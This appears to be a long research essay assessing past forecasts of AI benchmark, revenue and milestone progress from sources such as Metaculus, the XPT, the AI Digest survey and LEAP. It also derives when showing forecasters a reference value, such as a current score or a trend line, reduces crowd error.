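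A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%, and forecasters no longer erred in the same direction. Steinhardt had expected slightly more, as the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. On the Metaculus question page *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community's median was 76.3%, which was 6.7 points too high, with half its probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that superforecasters continued to underestimate benchmark progress, while machine learning researchers had become better calibrated.

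Bias therefore varies between groups and over time, and correcting one group's forecast using another group's past errors can easily make it worse. For example, adding the 37.6-point error from 2022 to the Metaculus median would have produced a forecast of 114%.

These comparisons also depend on when each forecast was made. On Metaculus, Barnett (2021) asked about the best MATH score before 2025, and the community forecast of 95% nearly matches the result of 94.8%. But the question stayed open until the day it resolved, by which time anyone could look up the score. To measure foresight, an organiser has to save the forecasts at a fixed date well before the outcome and score those.

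### Opposite biases can cancel

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a prize tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with forecast horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved clearly. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the crowd's forecasts were biased toward fast or slow progress. For each question, he recorded the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which the outcome fell. If a crowd is unbiased and states its uncertainty correctly, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions.

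Across all 69 questions, where outcomes fell within the crowd's forecast distributions did not differ detectably from an even spread. Dividing the questions by subject revealed differences. Benchmark results tended to fall in the upper part of the crowd's distribution, so the crowd had underestimated them. It had overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, but that result was consistent with no bias.

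Suppose that every benchmark result lands between the 50th and 100th percentiles of the crowd's forecast, and that an equal number of other questions land between the 0th and 50th, with both groups spread evenly. The combined percentiles are then spread evenly from 0 to 100, although the crowd was too low on every benchmark and too high on everything else, so no test of the combined data could find the problem.

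Pooling subjects can also hide bias when squared error is split into bias and question-specific shared error. If a crowd's forecasts are 10 points too low on ten benchmark questions and 10 points too high on ten other questions, its average error is zero and its mean squared error is 100. The pooled split counts the whole 100 as question-specific, as if the misses were unrelated and no correction could remove them. When the two subjects are analysed separately, the whole 100 is bias, and raising the benchmark forecasts by 10 points and lowering the others by 10 would remove it.

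The XPT shows a similar contrast between fields: its participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. An average across all fields would suggest that participants had no particular bias for or against technology.

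Prieto questions how relevant some of the other measures are. The list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers mostly covers machines for numerical simulation, some without the graphics chips used for AI. The number of new papers in a six-month window can depend on conference deadlines. So the result doesn't establish that forecasters generally overestimate the inputs to AI. It shows why an organiser should choose the categories before looking at the errors and report each one separately.

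Prieto also found no relation between accuracy and the number of people who answered a question, which ranged from about 25 to 100. Shared mistakes would explain this if they made up most of the crowd's error, but the benefit of adding people may instead level off before 25.

The crowd still had some skill. Metaculus analyzed all its resolved AI questions and reported that the crowd's Brier score on 64 yes-or-no questions was 0.207, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If the same forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the crowd would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score doesn't show that the crowd was biased. A version of the crowd forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50% scored 0.182. For 88 questions with numerical answers, Metaculus averaged the Brier score over every possible threshold.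 The ordinary crowd forecast scored 0.096 on these, against 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range.

Forecasts can be close on how many milestones will be reached but poor at predicting which ones. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about a long list of specific milestones, such as writing a school essay that would get high marks. Their aggregate forecasts implied that about 9 would be feasible by February 2023. A later count found 10 or 11, depending on whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was just becoming available, counts for the essay. That suggests almost no bias, yet the Brier score on the more generous count was 0.24, barely better than assigning 50% to every milestone. The count itself is uncertain because people who graded the list disagreed about sorting, speech transcription, translation and the strategy game StarCraft. The number of disputed milestones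 is larger than the difference between the forecast and the count.

### A year of fairly accurate benchmark forecasts

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey about AI progress in 2025. Most of the 421 participants came through the site's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. These cover machine learning research (RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts), programming (SWE-bench Verified), computer security (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and mathematics (FrontierMath).

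| Benchmark | Latest score shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | Miss | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | Result covers 5 of the 7 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | Same problems, many of them flawed |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 | No change noted |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | Most tasks changed in July 2025 |
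| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | Starting score and result from different evaluators |

On the four tests scored in percent, the crowd's forecasts averaged 6.6 points below the outcomes. The standard error was about 6 even if the misses were independent, so the crowd may have had a slight low bias or none. Its mean squared error was about 152, of which 43 came from the squared average miss and 109 from errors that forecasters shared on individual questions. Repeating the latest known scores would have given a mean squared error of about 1,220, eight times as large. People easily beat this no-change formula on these tests, unlike in the XPT as a whole.

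Participants misjudged the Cybench score for similar reasons. Those who explained their answers tended to stress how hard the test was without extending its trend, and many thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest dangerous hacking skills. With about 350 answers and a standard deviation of, say, 20 points, random differences between individuals would shift the mean forecast by only about one point, so nearly all of the 20-point miss was shared error.

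The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which describes the same survey, 138 of the ranked participants (a third) answered before the o3 announcement and 275 answered after it.

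These figures can be used to split the members' average squared error roughly into bias and disagreement. If each member of the earlier group has an error of −3 and each member of the later group an error of +1, in tenths of the result, the mean error is (1/3) × (−3) + (2/3) × 1 = −1/3. Its square is 0.11, and the variance around the mean is 3.56. Disagreement is therefore 3.56 / 3.67, or 97%, of the average squared error. This calculation treats each group's median as its mean and leaves out differences within the groups. Including those differences would make disagreement's share even larger.

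Only part of that disagreement is noise, because the later group had evidence that the earlier group lacked, though it overreacted to that evidence. The two groups' errors nearly cancelled because of how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement. If the survey had opened two weeks later, the crowd forecast would have been about 10% too high.

On any one question, individual forecasters' error is mostly shared if the group's mean forecast misses by more than the standard deviation of the members' forecasts. On MATH in 2022, the mean missed by 38 points and the standard deviation was at most 12.5, so the error was mostly shared. On FrontierMath, the standard deviation was larger than the miss.

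About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, the share of ranges that contained the result varied from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81%. These participants were not clearly overconfident or underconfident about benchmarks. But the roughly 130 ranges for each question were all checked against the same outcome, so this is at most five independent tests.

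### Was it still the same test?

OSWorld's maintainers update the test continuously. The July 2025 update changed most of the tasks, and a tenth of them use live data from the web. Part of the 12.6-point miss may reflect a change in the test's difficulty, but whether it became easier or harder can't be determined from the scores alone. The average miss is −6.6 points across all four percentage scores and −4.5 points without OSWorld.

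FrontierMath's problems stayed comparable during 2025, but the evaluator changed. OpenAI measured the starting score, about 25%, and Epoch AI measured the final one. Epoch's own best figure for o3 was 18.7%, so by its measurements the score rose 22 percentage points over the year, to 40.7%. The crowd had expected a rise of 16 points, from 24% to 40%. It forecast the final score almost exactly but may have underestimated the progress.

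The crowd's forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was higher than the published score, but some of the gap came from faulty tests in the benchmark. Epoch AI at first doubted that faulty problems explained why scores stopped near 81%, because earlier estimates put the share of errors at 5 to 10%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited (82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the expected answers, might then score no more than 84%.

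An organiser who finds a fault in a question should score the forecast by the original rules and report the fault alongside the result. Changing the outcome afterwards lets the grader choose which errors to forgive. The question can specify the version, the evaluator and the number of attempts from the start.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating their own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened and estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18.

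The programming forecast was among the biggest overestimates. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. AI tools also sped up AI research less than predicted, but OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combined their results. Averaging the categories gives between 58 and 66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, and the group considers these less central. The length of tasks AI can complete grew at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the graph originally published, which contained an error, and at 104% when measured against the trajectory the model should have produced. The forecasters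 graded themselves, though they explain these choices and publish the numbers.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, similarly writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. More extreme claims circulated on social media, including one listed in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2%. Such a list can't measure how common overestimates are, because people are more likely to post and collect striking predictions, but it does show that people don't always underestimate benchmark results.

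### Early results from the expert panel

LEAP, the expert panel, clearly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the test's hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was credited with 33%, the score expected for 2030, within weeks of the survey closing. Under the question's rules, the final value for 2026 will be at least that high, so the median forecast for that year is at least 19 points too low.

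The small size of the test makes this miss less dramatic. GPT-5.2 was scored on problems from the third quarter of 2025, and according to a reader's comment under FRI's article, only 15 of them were hard. GPT-5.2 solved five. The top four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems out of 15, so the forecast was off by three problems.

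The problem set also changes over time. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each problem would score between 20% and 47% on most sets of 15, by luck alone. Because the question is about the highest score any model achieves, lucky combinations of model and problem set raise the result. Forecasters could have allowed for both effects, but the 19 points still reflect more than a misjudgment of AI's programming skill.

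LEAP's FrontierMath question had its first deadline on 1 January 2026, when Epoch AI's figure was 40.7%. Anyone who repeated the 19% baseline from about half a year earlier was almost 22 points too low. But the Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review of the 2025 survey had expected in May that the score would clearly exceed 50%. About a quarter of the test's problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level, so he reasoned that a model that could solve most of the graduate problems would approach 75%. He later concluded that these levels don't separate the problems AI systems can solve from those they can't.

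The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey closed in January. Its questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The outcomes will be known only after the year ends.

### Were the questions chosen because AI was moving fast?

Organisers tend to ask about tests on which AI is improving quickly. Forecasters can see that improvement too, so this doesn't in itself make their forecasts too low. If some of the improvement was luck, forecasters who extend the trend will expect too much. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified. Some participants argued in late 2024 that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep middle of the curve, but the score then rose by only 9 points. The choice of questions does limit how widely a result applies, so forecasts that were too low for popular mathematics and language tests are no reason to raise a forecast about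 household robots.

Selecting questions by their outcome is a more serious problem, and it can happen unintentionally. For the XPT's Olympiad question, forecasters predicted the date when AI would reach gold level. The question had resolved by mid-2025 because AI reached that level in July. If AI had failed, the question would have stayed open, and the forecasters who expected a later date would not have been credited with a success. The early results of any set of date questions therefore include too many events that came sooner than expected.

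A forecast of the highest score on a benchmark by a given date can be proven too low as soon as a model beats it, as happened with LiveCodeBench Pro, but it can't be proven too high until that date. Suppose a panel makes 20 such forecasts for the end of 2027, and 10 turn out too low and 10 too high. In mid-2027 an observer might find that models have already beaten six of the forecasts and that none has been proven too high, and wrongly conclude that the panel is strongly biased towards low forecasts. An organiser can avoid this error by scoring forecasts only after their deadlines, including those that models beat early.

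That rule excludes the Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro for now. It leaves the three XPT test scores, Steinhardt's contest, the Metaculus tournament's benchmark questions with fixed dates, and the survey about 2025. Forecasts tended to be too low in all of these except the survey.

### One surprise or several?

One better training method could still have caused all three surprising XPT scores. If the probabilities in the XPT table are each group's chance of a score at least as high as the one reached, and the three results were independent, the domain experts had a 2.3% chance of seeing all three (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435). The superforecasters had a 0.13% chance, or about one in 740. Both groups look badly biased on this calculation.

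If the results depend on one another, multiplying the three probabilities gives far too small a number. The chance of all three results together can then be as high as the lowest of the three probabilities, which is 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters. A 21.4% chance is no evidence that the experts were biased, while a 7.2% chance gives moderate reason to suspect that the superforecasters were. The true chance is somewhere between the product and this upper limit, probably nearer the limit, because the same few models tend to set the records on all three tests.

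Different periods provide better evidence than more benchmarks. The record contains roughly three:

| Period | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | Steinhardt's contest | Far too low on MATH |
| Late 2022 to the end of 2024 | XPT test scores | Too low, especially among superforecasters |
| 2025 | AI Digest survey | About right, perhaps slightly low |

Most outcomes in the Metaculus tournament came before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, within the years already covered, so the tournament doesn't add a separate period. Even in the second period, some forecasters overestimated the 2023 MATH result.

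If a crowd's errors were equally likely to go in either direction, they would go in the same direction in all three periods one time in four, so such a run is weak evidence for a permanent bias. The crowds also differed. The participants in the 2025 survey expected human-level AI much sooner than most experts do, so their accuracy doesn't show that a panel of superforecasters would now be accurate too.

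Superforecasters had seen the jump in MATH scores before the XPT ended in October 2022, but they still gave low probabilities to the scores that followed. They were too low again in the second year of Steinhardt's forecasts. An organiser who relies on superforecasters to predict benchmark scores one to three years ahead should expect their forecasts to be too low more often than too high, and might add forecasters who have been too high before. The misses have ranged from nearly 38 points below the result to 7 above, so adding a fixed number of points to every forecast isn't justified.

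### Revenue and adoption

Forecasts of AI's use in the economy have been both too high and too low. The median participant in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but they reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the participants' 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any question.

Some of this shared error came from the survey itself. It showed everyone a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline shown. Multiplying the correct baseline by 3.4 gives $21.8 billion, which would have closed about half of the gap, measured in doublings. That is an upper estimate of the baseline's effect, because it assumes that everyone multiplied the number they saw.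 The rest of the gap arose because revenue rose to about 4.8 times its starting level, while many participants expected it to double or triple.

The same people overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts for these three questions have a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

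Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because it also depends on prices and a few heavy users. LEAP's forecasts cover use more directly. Besides the forecast that AI will assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects it to use 7% of the country's electricity and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. None of these forecasts has reached its deadline. The revenue result gives some reason to think that informed people underestimated demand for AI in 2025, but the Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated economic indicators a few years earlier. Neither result justifies adjusting the 18% forecast.

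### Distant milestones

The longest interval in the record is the six and a half years between the 2016 survey and the count of its milestones in early 2023. Most of the other forecasts had horizons between six months and three years. No comparable record exists for forecasts about 2040 or 2100, and good results on nearer questions are weak evidence that those forecasts will be accurate.

In the XPT, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risks by 2100. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups' accuracy scores didn't differ significantly.

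Two people can both forecast fast progress on benchmarks and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. One may expect a late date because they think benchmarks measure little of what a job requires, while the other expects the remaining abilities to follow within a few years. The next year's test scores will not settle their disagreement. The AI Futures Project remarks that the 2025 crowd was about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030, which "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for that year. The word "naively" is needed because participants with later dates scored just as well.

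In the XPT, domain experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the superforecasters' squared error will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83. If he doesn't, both errors will be below 0.01, and the result will barely distinguish between the two groups. The groups agreed more closely about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Both groups' forecasts were too low even for the test scores due within a few years, where they agreed most.

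## Working out when a shared reference lowers error

An organiser can show all forecasters a reference value even though past misses don't justify a fixed correction to crowd forecasts on AI questions. The reference value changes individual forecasts and the crowd forecast by the same rule, but it can reduce the error of one while increasing the error of the other.

### The effect of pull

Take a question with the outcome *y*. Without a reference value, a forecaster answers y + b + e, where *b* is the group's shared error and *e* is this person's own deviation. The deviations average zero across people and have a variance of *s*, all of it noise. The reference value is y + d, so *d* is the reference's own error. After seeing it, everyone moves a share *w* of the way toward it:

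new forecast = (1 − w)(y + b + e) + w(y + d)

Subtracting the outcome gives

new error = (1 − w)b + wd + (1 − w)e

The first two terms are the same for everyone, and only the last one differs between people. Squaring and averaging gives

expected squared error = ((1 − w)b + wd)² + (1 − w)²s

For the mean of *n* independent forecasters, *s* becomes s/n. A pull between 0 and 1 always shrinks the noise term, but it can shrink or enlarge the shared error.

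At w = 0, the slope of this expression is 2(bd − b² − s). A small pull therefore lowers the error only if

s + b² > bd

This holds whenever the group and the reference err in opposite directions, because *bd* is then negative. It also holds if they err in the same direction and the reference is closer to the outcome. If the reference is instead further from the outcome, a small pull helps only if there is enough noise to remove.

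Setting the slope to zero gives the best pull:

best w = (b(b − d) + s) / ((b − d)² + s)

A negative result means the best pull is 0, and a result above 1 means everyone should copy the reference. Since the error is quadratic in *w*, any pull smaller than twice the calculated value lowers the error. An organiser can choose the reference but not the pull, and needs an experiment to measure it.

### One reference, two verdicts

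Suppose the best score on a benchmark will turn out to be 70%. Forecasters who see no reference average 50%, so *b* is −20 points. Their standard deviation is 40 points, as it would be if half answered 10% and half answered 90%. This example uses an unusually noisy group to make the effect easy to see. The pull is 0.4. The organiser could show last year's score of 20%, which is 50 points too low, or a trend line that reaches 80%, which is 10 points too high.

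| Forecast | Squared error with no reference | After seeing 20% | After seeing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 2,000 | 1,600 | 640 |
| Mean of 2 | 1,200 | 1,312 | 352 |
| Mean of 10 | 560 | 1,082 | 122 |
| Mean of 100 | 416 | 1,030 | 70 |

Using last year's score moves the shared error from −20 to 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−50) = −32 points, which raises its square from 400 to 1,024. For one person, the noise variance falls from 1,600 to 576, which more than offsets this increase and lowers the total squared error by a fifth. A crowd of 100 had a noise variance of only 16 to begin with, so using the score reduces that variance by about 10 but adds 624 to the squared shared error, making the crowd's total about two and a half times as large. Even for the mean of two people, the total rises from 1,200 to 1,312.

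For one person shown 20%, a pull of 0.4 happens to be the best. For the crowd of 100, the formula gives a negative number, so the organiser should not show last year's score. With the trend line, the best pulls are 0.88 for one person and 0.67 for the crowd.

At a pull of 0.4, any reference above about 6% would lower the individual's error, but only a reference above about 49%, roughly the crowd's own average, would lower the crowd's. A reference of 100% would help the crowd more than the correct answer of 70%. It leaves the crowd of 100 with a squared error of only 6, compared with 150, because the exaggeration cancels the group's low bias. Choosing a reference this way requires already knowing the bias.

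The standard deviation of the forecasts falls from 40 to 24 points no matter which number the organiser shows, so closer agreement after seeing a reference is not evidence that the panel has become more accurate.

### Shrinkage

Statisticians move noisy estimates toward a fixed value on purpose, a method they call shrinkage. If the group has no shared error, the best pull simplifies to

best w = s / (s + d²)

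If the reference is 10 points off, this gives it a weight of 0.94 for one of the noisy forecasters above and 0.14 for the mean of a hundred, because a noisier estimate should move further toward the reference.

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved a surprising result about shrinkage. Anyone who estimates at least three quantities from unbiased, normally distributed data with equal and known noise can lower the total expected squared error by shrinking toward any fixed reference. The method sets the pull from the data:

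w = (k − 2)s / (sum of the squared gaps between estimates and references)

where *k* is the number of quantities. For four crowd forecasts with a noise variance of 16, the pull is 0.08 if each forecast is 10 points from its reference and 0.003 if each is 50 points away. A distant reference thus has almost no effect. A person who has just seen a number follows no such rule, and a crowd that forecasts AI milestones may well be biased, so the theorem doesn't protect an organiser who shows a bad reference.

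Bias also prevents anyone from working out the best pull when the forecasts come in. The denominator in the general formula is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the reference, which an organiser can calculate from forecasts collected before anyone sees the reference. In the benchmark example, it is 2,500 for both references, because 20% and 80% are equally far from the group's average of 50%. But the best pull for the crowd is 0 for one reference and 0.67 for the other. To choose between them, the organiser has to judge whether the group's average is too high or too low.

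An organiser with good grounds for that judgment doesn't need to show anyone the reference. They can collect the forecasts first and then average the crowd forecast with the reference, using a weight fixed in advance. This lets them set *w* and preserves the original forecasts, so they can check later whether the adjustment helped.

### When some people move further than others

If the pull varies between people, a reference removes less noise. Let it have a mean of *w* and a variance of *v*, and suppose it is unrelated to what people would otherwise have answered. The group's average moves as before, but two people who would have given the same forecast can now give different ones. The variance of individual forecasts becomes

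(1 − w)²s + v((b − d)² + s)

where *s* is the individual noise. The added term is *v* times the average squared distance between people's original forecasts and the reference.

Suppose half the benchmark forecasters ignore the reference and the other half move 0.8 of the way towards it. The mean pull is still 0.4, *v* is 0.16, and the added variance is 0.16 × 2,500 = 400. A typical member shown last year's score then has an expected squared error of 2,000, the same as with no reference. A typical member shown the trend line has an expected squared error of 1,040 instead of 640. For the mean of 100 people, the added squared error is only 4.

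A group that nearly agrees can become more scattered. If its standard deviation is 10 points and the reference is 60 points from its average, the same uneven pull raises the variance from 100 to 628. An organiser risks this by showing a panel a number that most members find implausible. According to Murphy and colleagues, the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A leader's predicted date might move some panelists a long way and leave others unmoved.

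The pull can also depend on a person's original forecast, which changes how the group's average moves. The forecasters who answered 10% or 90% average 50% before they see the 20% reference. If everyone has a pull of 0.4, their average drops to 38%. If only the high half moves, with a pull of 0.8, its members end at 34% and the average drops to 22%. If only the low half moves, with the same pull of 0.8, its members end at 18% and the average rises to 54%. The mean pull is 0.4 in all three cases. The group averages alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so an organiser needs each person's forecasts from before and after seeing the reference.

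### A reference that makes different mistakes

With a set of resolved questions, an organiser can replace *b*² and *bd* in the condition with their averages. The next table adds two possible references to the earlier four-question example:

| Question | Crowd's error | Current score's error | Trend line's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −40 | +10 |
| B | −10 | −20 | +20 |
| C | −20 | −50 | −20 |
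| D | +20 | −10 | +30 |
| Mean squared error | 450 | 1,150 | 450 |
| Average product with the crowd's error | 450 | 550 | 125 |

Even a small pull toward the current score would raise the crowd's mean squared error, because the average product of the crowd's errors and the current score's errors (550) is larger than the crowd's mean squared error (450). The trend line is no more accurate than the crowd, but it makes different mistakes, so the same average product is only 125. The best pull toward it is (450 − 125)/650 = 0.5, which cuts the crowd's mean squared error to 287.5. An organiser should therefore look for a reference whose errors are unrelated to the crowd's, even if a more accurate one that repeats the crowd's mistakes is available.

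The survey about AI progress in 2025 allows a rough check. On its four tests scored in percent, the crowd had a mean squared error of about 152 after seeing the latest scores. The average product of the crowd's errors and the errors of the latest scores was larger, at 373, so moving the crowd's forecasts further toward those scores would have made them worse. Moving a single participant's forecasts slightly further would have helped only if their noise had a standard deviation above about 15 points.

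A base rate would have been a better reference than the latest score. One version predicts each test's gain from the average gain on the other three. Its mean squared error was 545, less than half that of repeating the latest scores, and the average product of its errors and the crowd's was 233. Moving forecasts slightly toward it would have helped individuals with a noise level above 9 points but made the crowd's forecast worse. The comparison favours the base rate, because nobody knew the other tests' gains when the year began. It also covers only four questions from one year, so it can't establish how well base rates work in general.

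### Comparing candidate references

For a question about the highest value an AI model will reach by a given date, the usual candidates have different likely errors:

| Reference | Likely error | Effect on a crowd forecast that is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | Too low by all the progress still to come | Lowers it further |
| Trend line | High or low, and larger for distant dates | Helps if the line is moderately above the forecast |
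| Base rate | High or low, depending on the comparison cases | Helps if it is moderately above the forecast |
| Crowd's own median | About the same as the crowd's | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Published scenario | Depends on the author and date, sometimes very large | Can correct it or overshoot |

The current value is the only reference whose error has a known direction. A record can't fall, so it can't be above the outcome unless someone rescores the test. If a crowd expects some progress but too little, its forecast is also below the outcome but closer to it, so pulling the forecast toward the current value increases the error. Withholding the current value can also do harm, because people who don't know it may guess wildly.

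Current values also contain measurement error, and everyone who sees the number shares that error. One example is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed as a measure of AI capability. It is the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or longer.

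The reference also has to measure the same quantity as the question. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A forecaster who uses the 50% figure to answer a question about 80% success starts from a reference more than ten times too high.

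A trend line allows for progress, but its error depends on which past period's rate of progress continues. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. The values projected from these two rates differ by a factor of about 1.8 after eight months and about 14 after three years. In the 2022 tournament, the crowd's median didn't beat a formula that extended the trend, but many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities.

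The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defends an exponential trend because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR has seen no slowdown that would let it estimate a ceiling. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A trend line that covers the easier range may predict growth through the harder range poorly.

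An organiser can make this uncertainty visible by showing several rates. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), a prediction market question on Manifold, gives the current 50% horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes. It also lists the doubling times required for several answers: about nine months for 6 hours, seven for 8 hours and 5.3 for 12 hours. Traders spread their bets widely, and at one point no range had more than 22% of the probability. It isn't clear how much the list contributed to this spread, but at least it doesn't present one forecast as the normal answer.

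The crowd's own median is a special case because *d* is about equal to *b*. Moving everyone's forecast toward it reduces individual noise but not the shared error, so it doesn't help someone who will use the mean.

Showing the median too early can increase error, though. Suppose the organiser publishes the mean of the first four benchmark forecasts, which has a noise variance of 1,600/4 = 400, and a hundred later forecasters move toward it with a pull of 0.4. The early group's noise then contributes 0.4² × 400 = 64 to the expected squared error of their average, and adding more people doesn't reduce this contribution because they all share the same noise. The total expected squared error rises from 416 to about 470.

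Published scenarios may look independent of the trend line even when they use the same data. The first method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends METR's trend, so showing a panel both the trend and the scenario partly repeats the same evidence. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong reader took an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 from one of the scenario's curves. That is about nine times the 27 minutes measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The error in the originally published graph may explain part of the gap.

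Forecasts of this kind also go out of date. The scenario's forecasters now revise their timelines regularly, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made them slightly shorter. Ajeya Cotra of METR made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she explains that a month later she found the ones on software engineering much too conservative. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high, so we can't tell from even an expert's record whether her next forecast will be too high or too low.

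Whether a scenario is a good reference also depends on the exact question. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These estimates are a strong reason not to use the scenario's numbers for a question about AI's work inside companies. They don't show that the scenario would mislead forecasters as badly on a question about METR's benchmark, whose tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria.

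### The 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question that can serve as a worked example. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and this horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and 255 days of the year remained. If the trend continues,

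year-end value = 1.5 × 2^(255 / doubling time in days)

A doubling time of 207 days, slightly less than seven months, gives 1.23 doublings and a value of about 3.5 hours. A doubling time of four months gives 2.09 doublings and about 6.4 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

Suppose the year-end value will be one of these two, 3.5 or 6.4 hours. The errors of the possible references, in doublings, would be:

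| Reference | If the value is 3.5 hours | If the value is 6.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Value in April, 1.5 hours | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| Slower trend line, 3.5 hours | 0 | −0.9 |
| Faster trend line, 6.4 hours | +0.9 | 0 |

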